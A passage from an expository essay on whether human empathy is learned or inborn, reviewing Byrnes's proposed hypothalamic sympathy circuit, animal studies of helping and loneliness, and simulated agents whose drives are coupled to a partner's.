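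Some evidence suggests that animals unlearn such reactions. Carrillo, Migliorati and colleagues (2015), in *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain*, had rats that had themselves experienced shocks watch a familiar rat receive shocks in six sessions. The observers froze in the first session, then less and less, and hardly at all by the end. This looks like extinction, but the observers also yawned more and more, and a drug that blocks the production of stress hormones suppressed the yawning. The rats may therefore have remained upset but shown it differently.

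Kulveit, who had earlier defended bodily cues against Turner, offered a different reason to expect empathy. People are hard to predict, and the most efficient way for a brain to predict someone is to simulate being in their situation. If the situation is unpleasant, the simulation will be unpleasant too. Byrnes agrees that people simulate one another in this way, but not that they must share the feeling. He says that when a brain draws an analogy, it also keeps track of why the original was good or bad. Being punched is bad because it hurts, so if nothing else were involved, I could notice that Ahmed's being punched resembles my being punched and not be bothered, since it doesn't hurt me. Another commenter gave the good example of chuckling as he quite accurately pictures his opponent's dismay at his sudden comeback in a strategy game.

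### What could preserve it

Byrnes had already put a short version of his objection to Millidge in 2023, with chocolate in place of tofu. Millidge replied that people do lose empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to sights they see often, so some unlearning does happen. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, the brain has a mechanism that supplies actual reward when the spillover occurs. A brain region might distinguish friends from enemies and return a positive or negative reward accordingly, which would produce shared happiness with friends and gloating over enemies.

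This is a substantial concession, because if seeing your hug triggers a real reward, r is no longer 0 in that row of the table, and that reward keeps the value from fading. Millidge leaves open whether the mechanism is learned or innate. If it is learned, it needs its own reward to keep it from fading, and the original problem returns. If it is innate, people have an inborn social drive that makes use of the spillover. Byrnes asked how the region could tell friends from enemies, and Millidge had no detailed answer. The two agree more than the titles of their essays suggest, since both think that evolution shaped human sympathy and that the overlap between self and other plays a part.

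Millidge's view explains reflexes more easily. Byrnes admits that he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. His explanation is that even if a flash in the corner of your eye means a blow only 2% of the time, you should tense your stomach every time, because 50 needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury. A brain built on this principle would learn very little from false alarms, so a flinch could persist through years of watching other people get hurt. This reasoning doesn't extend to giving away money or risking one's life, which are serious mistakes for a selfish learner. Byrnes says that people have submitted to torture out of empathy, and that a momentary unpleasant thought is much too weak to explain this.

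A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed that no special mechanism is needed when other people's welfare predicts one's own. Young children can't look after themselves, and a child whose mother is happy is more likely to be fed. Even the child's smile may help to make her happy. In the example, suppose that you are kinder to me after somebody hugs you, and that this is worth 0.4 to me on average. The value I place on your being hugged then settles at 0.4. That value is accurate, so nothing corrects it.

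Byrnes replied that such a person would be kind only while it benefited him. As a child, Byrnes learned not to drive because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. If people drop childhood habits this easily, he saw no reason why an adult with an independent income should keep caring about his parents. He added that teenagers are notorious for neglecting their parents' feelings while they still depend on them. The commenter answered that kindness, unlike not driving, remains useful in almost every environment an adult meets. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett similarly argued that people in peaceful, prosperous societies learn that hurting others seldom benefits them, and come to hold this as a moral principle instead of a practical rule. He thought this was why they don't turn on one another as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes objected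 that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are also nearly always good ideas, but nobody thinks it immoral to do otherwise. Barnett agreed that people turn only some useful habits into principles, and suspected that these are the habits that earn other people's trust.

The commenter explains well why people care about those they live with. Families, friends and colleagues reward kindness often enough to keep its value from fading. It is harder to explain why someone would return a wallet they found on an empty street. For a simple learner, this might be one unrewarded act among hundreds of rewarded ones, and would hardly change what it had learned. But a person with a rich world model knows in advance that nobody will thank them. In such cases a larger model weakens the case for learned kindness, because it makes people better at recognising when kindness won't be rewarded.

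### Paying people to be glad for someone

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, *Psychological Science*, 2025) reports four online experiments, with 1,500 adults in the United States, that tested whether another person's happiness can acquire value in this way. According to *How the Brain Learns to Care*, Ileana Wachtel's article for the researchers' university, participants saw a cartoon character in everyday scenes, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed how much the participant had gained or lost. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants, while the character's unhappiness predicted gains for others.

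The researchers then showed new scenes with the same character. Participants who had earlier been rewarded when the character was happy reported more empathy, even though the new scenes brought no reward. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes they lost points by choosing the card it liked. Those who had learned to associate its happiness with reward were still more likely to choose that card, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

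Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful" and says that it remained after the rewards stopped, but doesn't say for how long. Learned values, like that of the dog's bell, fade only gradually, so the effect may still have been fading. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show the character's happy moments many times without reward and find that the concern didn't decline.

The transfer to new scenes is more important, because participants' feelings shouldn't have carried over to different events if they had merely learned to like a particular smile or the picture of the dog. They seem to have attached value to the idea that the character was happy. Learning can evidently do this without an inborn circuit that recognises happiness, as long as some other reward follows. So the symbol grounding problem doesn't prevent people from learning to care about an abstract mental state.

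The experiments don't show that learning can create concern where none existed, because the participants were adults who presumably already cared about other people. The training may only have strengthened or weakened that concern for one character. The groups may also have differed partly because some participants made money from the character's misfortunes and so learned to enjoy them.

Empathy can also change without any payment. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) reports three studies, supported by a control study, in which people watched a stranger react to someone else's pain. Their own empathy rose or fell with the stranger's. Where it rose, they were also willing to give more time to help another person. Both sets of results fit the learning view, but they also fit the adjusted-circuit view, since experience could alter the strength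 of an inborn drive.

### Simulated agents that need food

In a simulation, the designer decides what is innate and can therefore test what a purely selfish reward produces. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents whose only motive is to keep their own energy near a set level. Their simplest world copies an experiment with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can't reach any. At every step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets the partner's energy to high. An agent with high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless it gets food, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

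Each agent has a drive D, which measures how far it is from where it should be, and a fall in D is rewarding. D is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared a possessor that knew nothing about its partner with one that could observe the partner's energy, and with one whose own drive also included the partner's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They call this coupling. A fourth possessor had both observation and coupling.

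Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing the food carries a 10% risk that the possessor's energy drops to low, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. Without coupling, feeding the partner does nothing to lower the possessor's drive, so eating is always better, however well the possessor knows that its partner is starving. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's own drive by 0.5 × 2.94, or about 1.47, so passing beats eating by about 1.18 in that step.

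The trained agents behaved accordingly. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't observe the partner passed food constantly, regardless of need, while those that could learned to pass it mainly when the partner needed it. Observing the partner therefore improved the timing of the help but didn't motivate it. Yoshida and Man had reported these results a year earlier in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), where the agents had direct access to each other's internal states.

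Real animals don't have such access, so the 2025 version added a numerical equivalent of facial expressions. Every agent turns its energy level into a visible pattern by the same fixed rule. The possessor learns to read its own pattern, then applies what it has learned to its partner's. Yoshida and Man tested this in a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner at the other, so the possessor had to fetch food and carry it across to help. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

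| What the possessor had | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Estimate of the partner's energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling alone | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and an estimate of the energy | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so one that starts at the set level of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. When an agent only observed its partner, the partner lived about as long as it would have alone. Coupling extended the partner's survival several times over, even when the possessor had never learned to read expressions and reacted to a roughly random misreading. Yoshida and Man didn't expect coupling to help in that case and can't yet fully explain why it did.

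Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a smaller agent that doesn't learn, so that he could calculate exactly when its choice changes. The possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor eats its one item of food unless the weight on the partner's distress is above about 0.91, which is nearly the weight on its own distress. Giving the food away lowers the possessor's final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raises the partner's from 0.19 to 0.44. In a longer task, in which the agent had to carry food down a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when energy ran down slowly. When energy ran down faster, no weight that Sanyal tried produced a rescue in time. The agent also stopped helping when he switched the coupling off or fed it a wrong signal about the partner's energy.

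These results are clear, but they support only limited conclusions about human motives. Sanyal points out that without coupling, the partner's state can't influence his agent's choices, so the failure of mere observation follows from the design. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, the partner can never return a favour, which excludes the commenter's case. Only one of their worlds allows for favours. In it, both agents roam a field, and an injured agent can't move until the other feeds it. Helping still didn't develop without coupling. But each agent had only a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and it discounted a reward 100 steps away to roughly a third of its value. A living partner was therefore worth little to it, whereas a human child needs its parents every day.

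*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a simulated agent that gave up some of its own freedom of action so that its pet could move around more. The agent did this once its representation of the world included the pet's states, although its goal didn't mention anyone else's welfare. Agents of this type seek variety in their future actions and states, so including the pet's states made the pet's movements part of what the agent was trying to vary. The result therefore fits the other simulations, because the agent's goal was still coupled to the pet. The same change to the representation would not have this effect on an agent that wants only food.

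Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, came closest to building Millidge's spillover deliberately. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, training only on its own experiences, then applies the same predictor to what it sees others do, as though it were in their place. Every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so the predictor treats other agents' experiences like the agent's own. This resembles the hug example with no "you" feature and with learning switched off while the agent watches others, which keeps the estimates from fading.

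The designers still had to give the agents a reason to act on those estimates. In one of their games, pulling a lever costs an agent 1 point. If at least three of the five agents pull it in the same step, a door opens, and every agent waiting there gains 10. The highest possible total is 17 points, with two agents at the door and three at the lever. Agents rewarded only for their own gains never learned to pull the lever. When Mohamed and colleagues added a reward for others' estimated gains, the agents reached 17, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards. In another game, where agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, the estimates remained useful even when two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. An agent can therefore use its own experience to judge how others are doing, accurately enough to cooperate, without special access to their feelings.

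Millidge's account has no such added term, because he thinks the brain uses one value estimate for everything it imagines, including other people's pain. If he is right, a spillover that lasted would be enough to move a person to act. Mohamed and colleagues kept the estimates about others separate from the agent's own rewards, so their result doesn't refute him. Testing his claim would require an agent with a single value estimate, a world model that represents itself and others with the same concepts, and plenty of opportunity to learn from watching others. By the same calculation as in the hug example, this agent should stop caring about others fairly soon.

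## A proposed inborn circuit that responds to other people's feelings

In the hug example, my pleasure at seeing you hugged faded because I got a reward of 0 each time it happened. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's state was part of their own drive. Byrnes proposes that evolution built a similar link between other people's states and our own drives into the human hypothalamus and brainstem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, whose central sections he rewrote in May 2026, describes how this link might work.

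### Noticing that someone is there

The circuit begins with crude brainstem detectors for conspecifics (members of the same species). In people they might respond to a face, a gait, a voice or a touch. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have such detectors, because nearly all of them treat their own kind differently when they mate, fight, huddle or care for young. *Neural circuits of social behaviors* (Wei, Talwar and Lin, 2021) reviews the rodent versions, which rely mainly on smell. When a mouse sniffs another at close range, a special organ in its nose picks up pheromones. The signal passes through the amygdala and neighbouring areas to groups of cells in the medial hypothalamus that are essential for mating, attack and parenting, all of which mice can do without training.

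Byrnes proposes that each detector can set off a "social attention reflex", a brief, involuntary shift of attention. Until April 2026 he called it a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, and he renamed it to suggest something fast, like a startle.

The next component extends the reflex to people who are absent. A predictor in the learning areas learns which thoughts tend to accompany the reflex and can then trigger it when those thoughts occur, much as another predictor learns to respond to the word "spider". This is why someone can feel for a friend they only hear on the phone or read about in a letter.

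This generalisation has a lasting effect because it happens before the reward, not after it. In his follow-up essay *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines a brain that punishes the sight of a spider but not the knowledge that one is nearby. Closing your eyes would end the punishment, and you would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. If a predictor instead triggers the punishment whenever you believe a spider is near, you keep treating unseen spiders as a threat. Millidge's spillover changes only the learned value V, which later experience corrects, whereas Byrnes's predictors change the reward r itself, so there is no error to correct.

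One reader asked why such a predictor wouldn't learn to respond to everything in view. For example, someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement might become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that they would, very slightly. One incident is weak evidence that the bike, the basement or the lighting signals danger, and repeated uneventful encounters with other bikes would presumably erase the fear. Seeing spiders on five bikes in five places would produce a noticeable fear of bikes.

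### Reading what the other person feels

The hypothalamus needs a signal that represents Zoe's feelings in order to react to them. Byrnes builds this signal from interoception, the sense of one's own body, which includes pain, warmth and a racing heart. The cortex forms concepts of these feelings, but they are unlabeled, like all its concepts. The hypothalamus and brainstem have their own signals for whether the body is aroused or in pain, so a predictor, which Byrnes calls an "interoceptive concept finder", can learn which concepts go with which bodily state.

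This predictor learns only while a person is attending to their own body. At other times its learning rate α is 0. In Byrnes's example, someone reading a novel about a furious character has an active concept of rage but is at most mildly annoyed. If the predictor kept learning during the reading, it would learn that the concept of rage has little to do with being enraged.

When the social attention reflex fires, the brain briefly stops attending to the observer's own bodily sensations. The rest of the scene then determines which concepts of feelings become active. If Zoe looks tense, the concept of stress becomes weakly active, and the predictor, which has learned only from the observer's own stress, sends a stress signal to the hypothalamus. A gate lets this signal through only while the reflex is active, so the circuit can treat it as information about Zoe. The whole process takes a fraction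 of a second.

A child feels pleasure, notices that they are smiling, and links the two, so no gene has to specify what a smile means. Later, somebody else's smile activates the concept of a smile, then the concept of pleasure, then the predictor. The link between the concept of pleasure and the predictor persists because learning is off at that moment.

A commenter doubted that the overlap is strong enough, because the thought "she's happy" may resemble the thought "I'm happy" without resembling happiness itself. The commenter thought inborn responses to facial expressions, including very fleeting ones, would make a more reliable link. Byrnes replied that a learned association from a feeling to its outward signs can also run in reverse. He doubts the facial theory because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and because people readily notice things that trigger inborn reactions,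 such as a ball flying at their face, but seldom notice fleeting expressions. The point about blind people shows only that faces can't be the sole cue, since tone of voice might also work. Nobody has yet shown that the reverse association is strong enough to drive a reward.

The circuit can respond only to feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the observer's cortex can represent that, but the hypothalamus has no signal for saxophones. Byrnes also uses this restriction to answer Turner's argument from the genome. The circuit needs a signal for being upset, which the body already provides, and a way to mark when that signal refers to somebody else, so genes don't have to specify where the cortex represents the thought "Zoe is upset."

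### From a feeling to a reward

Two more settings turn Zoe's apparent feeling into a reward for the observer. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether her pleasure feels good or bad to the observer, and arousal, a momentary jump in alertness, determines how strongly. Byrnes, for example, regards both his neighbour and his boss as friends, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's moods because more is at stake.

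Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams. In simplified code, with multiplication as the simplest way to combine the settings, it looks like this:

```
if the social attention reflex fires:
    stop attending to own body for a moment
    feeling = output of the feeling predictor   # pleasure +, displeasure −
    reward  = feeling × friend_or_enemy × arousal
else if attending to own body:
    train the feeling predictor on own pleasure or displeasure
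```

Suppose Zoe opens a letter, learns that she has failed an exam, and looks disappointed. Seeing her sets off the observer's reflex, and the predictor outputs −1, for displeasure. If Zoe is a friend, with a setting of +0.8, and arousal is 0.5, the observer's reward is −1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, so her disappointment hurts the observer too. If the observer then cheers her up, the reward rises to +0.4, and the observer learns that comforting Zoe is worthwhile.

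If Zoe is an enemy, everything is the same up to and including the predictor's output of −1. But the setting is now −0.8, so the reward is +0.4 and the observer gloats.

| Zoe is | She seems | Feeling | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | Upset | −1 | +0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| A friend | Happy | +1 | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| An enemy | Upset | −1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
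| An enemy | Happy | +1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| A friendly boss | Upset | −1 | +0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

With this circuit, I would get a reward of 0.4 each time I saw a friend hugged, so the value I place on their hugs would settle at 0.4 instead of 0, even if the friend never did me any favours.

Byrnes had asked Millidge how a brain region could tell friends from enemies, and Byrnes's own answer is incomplete. He suggests that people who are around when good things happen, such as someone who brings food to a hungry person, drift towards "friend", and that many other inborn circuits also affect whether someone is treated as a friend or an enemy. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* cites studies that found something similar in rats. Males became more helpful towards partners that had helped them, but not towards others. Females became more helpful towards both, though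 more so towards their helpers.

### What is inborn, what is learned and what is unknown

On this account, genes specify the detectors, the reflex, the gate, the two settings and the connections between them. The observer learns from experience what a disappointed face looks like, what an exam is, and who Zoe is. This puts Byrnes between the two main views. Like Millidge, he relies on a concept of feeling that covers both oneself and others, but he also needs an inborn reward with a purely social function, which Millidge's basic argument doesn't require. A richer world model would let the same circuit respond in more situations. For example, someone who can read can respond to the feelings of a person they know only from a letter.

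If Byrnes is right, the age of the circuit determines which view his proposal supports. If mice have the circuit, it is a conserved drive, and humans may have needed only a better world model to produce more social motives from it. A broad version of the learning view, which counts an old social reward among the conserved drives, could then be correct. If other animals lack the circuit, it is the kind of addition that the new-circuit view predicts.

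Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the essay goes on, and he can only guess where most of the cells are.

| Component | His confidence | Where the cells might be |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors of conspecifics | Very high | Brainstem areas for sight, hearing and other senses |
| Social attention reflex | Very high | Not found; perhaps the hypothalamus |
| Predictors that extend the reflex | Very high | Amygdala, lateral septum or nucleus accumbens |
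| Control of attention and learning rate | Fairly high | Several pathways, perhaps using acetylcholine |
| Readout of another's feelings | Fairly high | Not found; perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex |
| Friend-or-enemy setting | Speculative | Not found; probably the medial hypothalamus |
| Scaling by arousal | Speculative | The locus coeruleus, about 30,000 neurons, controls arousal; the link to the circuit is unknown |

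He suggests looking for the reflex by locating one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, then tracing where its cells send their signals and testing each target in turn. Until somebody does this, the circuit is a hypothesis about what the hypothalamus might compute, and the anatomy of most of its parts is unknown.

### Sympathy Reward and how it fails

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer. Sympathy Reward is pleasure when a friend seems to feel good and displeasure when a friend seems to feel bad. Schadenfreude Reward is the opposite response to an enemy's feelings. When a friend's feelings are about the observer, the circuit produces Approval Reward, which Byrnes thinks underlies much of people's concern for their reputation.

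The circuit can fail to produce sympathy in several ways, and each corresponds to a line of the code. The observer may not be thinking of the sufferer, or may not be reacting to them as a person, perhaps because the observer is focusing on a deformity instead of a face. The friend-or-enemy setting may be negative, or arousal may be low because the sufferer seems unimportant. The observer may also wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine.

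Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people also have a motive to cause these failures. The easiest way is to turn their attention elsewhere. Byrnes cites the burnout of people who work with trauma victims, and the way people drop a friend who is always miserable. People can't just decide to believe that the friend is happy, because the world model learns by predicting what happens, whether or not the resulting beliefs are pleasant. But they can avoid the evidence or find excuses. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and he thinks this requires other motives, such as love, anxiety that forces the problem back into mind, and the pleasure of being seen as kind.

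The circuit can also respond to things that have no feelings. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. The circuit can also motivate bad choices about real people. On its own, Sympathy Reward would motivate someone to slip a happiness drug into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. It also lets anyone who can act upset manipulate a sympathetic listener.

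These failures match everyday life, but they aren't strong evidence for the circuit, because almost any theory in which people dislike the thought of suffering predicts that they will sometimes look away. Finding the proposed parts in an animal whose hypothalamic activity researchers can record and control would be stronger evidence.

### A hunger for company

The best evidence that a hypothalamus can contain an inborn social drive concerns loneliness. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept adult female mice alone, away from their sisters, for up to five days. The longer the sisters had been apart, the more time they spent together when reunited, just as an animal eats more after a longer fast. An hour of company satisfied the need that had built up over five days. All six strains of mice showed the effect,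 though some much more strongly than others.

Liu and colleagues then found two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. The isolation cells were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when it had company, and the reunion cells did the opposite. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation cells in mice living in a group, the mice sought more contact. Given a choice, they also avoided the chamber where the light switched those cells on, so the activity itself seems to be unpleasant. Mice found activation of the reunion cells attractive, and it made isolated mice less eager for company. The reunion cells connect directly to the isolation cells and mostly inhibit them. Cells for hunger and fullness are arranged similarly, and Byrnes expects a similar arrangement for friend and enemy.

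The trigger was touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days were as eager for contact as mice kept entirely alone. Isolated mice became less eager after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel had no effect. Running through the cloth-lined tunnel inhibited more than 90% of the isolation cells and excited about 35% of the reunion cells.

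Most of these tests used between four and twelve mice, and one of the strains showed no preference for the cloth. Still, the researchers controlled the cells as well as recording them, which gives much stronger support than a correlation would. The result answers part of the argument from the genome, since it shows how genes can build a drive for something as abstract as company by attaching it to a crude cue. Lonely mice respond to the cloth tunnel much as motherless goslings respond to a boot. But a mouse could crave its sister's touch without caring how its sister feels, and Byrnes himself puts loneliness in a separate circuit.

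### Comforting a mouse in pain

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, tested something closer to sympathy. They injected a pain-causing component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself, and returned the mouse to a cagemate. The cagemate groomed it (72% of the care) and licked the injury (28%), mostly in the first 15 minutes. When the researchers added a local anaesthetic to the injection, the cagemate did less of both, so it was responding to the pain and not just the injection.

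The helpers' own stress also affected how much they helped. A drug that blocks a stress-hormone receptor made them help less. Helpers that could see, hear and smell the injured mouse through a divider, but couldn't touch it, had more stress hormone in their blood than those that could groom it. The more a helper groomed and licked, the less stress hormone both mice had after half an hour. The care tailed off, but not because of fatigue, since helpers that then met a second injured cagemate cared for it just as long.

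Geng and colleagues traced this behaviour to a chain of three brain regions. Cells in the hypothalamus release the hormone vasopressin onto cells in the central amygdala, which connect to a midbrain region involved in reward. Destroying these cells in either the hypothalamus or the amygdala reduced the care. Switching on the amygdala cells made mice groom even healthy cagemates, though they licked the neck only if the cagemate was in pain. Mice also preferred a chamber where light activated the connection from the amygdala to the midbrain, so caring may be rewarding in itself.

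This is the nearest thing yet to the compassion half of Byrnes's circuit, because it starts with another animal's distress and ends in reward. It includes the hypothalamus and the amygdala, where he would expect an inborn signal and a learned predictor, respectively. However, the experiments don't show what the mice were responding to. A fixed cue, such as the smell of a stressed mouse, could trigger the response without the helper's brain representing the other mouse's feelings. Switching on the amygdala cells in a mouse that was alone made it lick the air, so some of their activity drives licking itself rather than a motive to help. The helpers may also have wanted mainly to calm themselves.

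### Reviving an unconscious mouse

Several research groups reported in 2025 that mice try to rouse an unconscious companion. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that mice respond in a stereotyped way, even to dead mice. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* shows a mouse pulling at a companion's tongue, perhaps to clear its airway. *Mice Exhibit Altruistic Rescue Behavior Driven by Oxytocin* (Hu, 2025) reports that mice behave this way towards anaesthetised companions without training or reward. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* reports that the behaviour can help the companion wake up.

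The hypothalamus takes part here too. The hormone oxytocin, released there and in the amygdala, probably drives the grooming, and blocking its receptors impaired the behaviour (Sun, Wu and Hong, 2025, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*; summarised in Live Science's *Mice administer 'first-aid' to friends*). Comforting seems to work differently, since Geng and colleagues' mice cared normally for a cagemate in pain even without the oxytocin gene. So mice probably have at least two partly separate systems for helping.

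Researchers disagree about what motivates the rescuers. Sun, from the team that tested mice with dead companions, told Live Science that the animals might be acting on instinct, without consciously intending to revive their companions. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* argues that oxytocin may merely make a mouse approach and investigate, which could easily lead to mouth contact if the other mouse is lying on its back. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that other researchers suspect selfish motives, such as preparing for whatever harmed the companion.

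Rescue is a weak test of Byrnes's circuit, whichever side is right. An anaesthetised mouse shows neither pleasure nor pain, so the circuit has little to detect. The behaviour looks more like an inborn routine that starts when a companion doesn't respond.

### Rats that feed a partner

Byrnes prefers evidence of flexible helping, in which an animal has to learn an arbitrary action that benefits another. Márquez and colleagues (2015), in *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients*, put two rats in adjacent T-shaped mazes. One rat, the helper, controlled the doors in both mazes. Only the helper got food if it went to one side, while both rats got food if it went to the other. The helper received the same amount either way.

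In *Lending a hand, or a paw* (2015), helpers chose to feed both rats about 70% of the time, and only one of the 15 was consistently selfish. Helpers developed no preference if the partner didn't reach towards the door that would feed it. But they weren't just following the partner, because they ignored its preference when the researchers trained it to favour one side while feeding it on both. Rats in a similar maze also chose food for both more often than chance in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task* (Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2015), which used a toy in place of the partner as a control.

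Other results are less encouraging. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, let rats choose between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, which suggests that a rat that frees a trapped companion may simply want company. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, a study from January 2026, dealt with this by preventing contact after the release. Some rats still freed the trapped rat, even when it came from outside their own group. The researchers couldn't rule out that these rats were relieving their own distress.

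Byrnes thinks it plausible that rodents have his circuit, but he grants that it isn't needed to explain either the maze experiment or Ben-Ami Bartal's work on trapped rats. Perhaps rats squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and the sound is an inborn reward. The helper would then feed its partner to hear the squeak, without needing any concept of how the partner feels. Byrnes also knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, so they might have the compassion half of the circuit without the spite half.

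There is some evidence that rats find another rat's squeak rewarding. *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task* cites findings that dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, when rats heard another rat's high-pitched 50 kHz calls, but not when they heard 22 kHz alarm calls. But the rise occurred only on the first trial, so the listeners may have been expecting food for themselves. There could also be an inborn penalty for the partner's frustration. Márquez and colleagues saw the two rats investigate each other more after selfish choices, which may have influenced the helpers.

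### An experiment to separate the explanations

Because Byrnes's circuit depends on what the observer has learned from its own feelings, and a partner's squeak does not, an experiment could separate their effects. Researchers would teach some rats that a striped spout gives sugar water and a plain spout gives bitter water, and teach other rats the opposite. Each rat would then choose which spout opened for a familiar partner. A screen would hide the partner while it drank, ultrasonic noise would mask its calls, and both spouts would give the partner the same water, so its behavior could not reveal a difference between them.

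If squeaks supply the reward, the observers should have no lasting preference, but if Byrnes's circuit supplies it, they should keep giving their partner the spout that they have found pleasant themselves. They might do this at first just because they like that spout, which is the spillover described in the hug example, but the effect should fade if the rats keep drinking from both spouts between trials. Offering the same choice with a toy in place of the partner would be a further check. A rat with the spite half of the circuit should also send a hostile partner to the bitter spout, which neither squeaks nor spillover would cause.

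A lasting preference would be strong evidence for a readout of the partner's feelings, and researchers could then silence candidate cell groups in the hypothalamus to see which ones the preference depends on. The absence of a lasting preference would be harder to interpret, because rats might have the circuit but be unable to work out that a partner behind a screen is enjoying its drink. In that case they would lack only the richer world model, and the same inborn circuit might do far more in a human.

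## Concern for reputation

Byrnes's circuit explains why you would want Zoe to be happy, but it doesn't obviously explain why you would want her to be happy with you, because the hypothalamus has no signal for what she is pleased about.

Byrnes once thought that concern for reputation required an extra inborn drive, which he called the "drive to feel liked / admired". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he argues that it doesn't, because the circuit fires most strongly when the other person is thinking about you.

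### Why eye contact matters

Eye contact indicates where another person's attention is, unlike most of the crude cues that set off the social attention reflex, such as a voice in the next room or a familiar walk. When Zoe meets your eye, turns to face you in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey", she is almost certainly thinking about you. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has inborn detectors for being the target of someone's attention, and that they are probably ancient, because a hiding mouse needs to run once a fox turns towards it.

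Eye contact also raises arousal, which multiplies the reward in the simplified formula from the previous section. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| What happens | Her feeling | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe laughs at a video across the room | +1 | +0.8 | 0.1 | +0.08 |
| Zoe turns to you and laughs at your joke | +1 | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Zoe turns to you, annoyed by your joke | −1 | +0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

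Zoe's laughter at your joke is ten times as rewarding to you as her laughter at the video. After many such episodes, thoughts of Zoe liking you or something you did best predict a large reward, so they acquire value. This is how Approval Reward arises. The learned world model represents Zoe's good opinion, and the circuit supplies a reward that usually coincides with it.

People sometimes look at you with strong feelings about something else. Zoe might turn to you beaming because she has just got engaged, and the circuit would reward you as much as if she had complimented you. This isn't a fatal problem, since people do enjoy hearing a friend's good news. But the derivation works only if people who look at you with strong feelings usually have those feelings about you, and Byrnes offers no measurements of how often they do.

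Byrnes thinks compassion and the wish for approval vary somewhat independently, even if one circuit produces both. He explains this with an imaginary woman called Phoebe, who reacts reliably to eye contact but hardly at all to a person at the edge of her vision or a voice in the distance. Her circuit therefore fires mostly when people are thinking about her, and she learns to want their admiration more than their happiness. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it, as many autistic people do, would tend to learn the opposite.

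Byrnes infers that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. The explanation also makes his theory harder to refute, since some pattern of reactions could explain almost any mixture of the two motives. A fair test would have to measure people's arousal separately, for example by pupil size, before asking what they care about.

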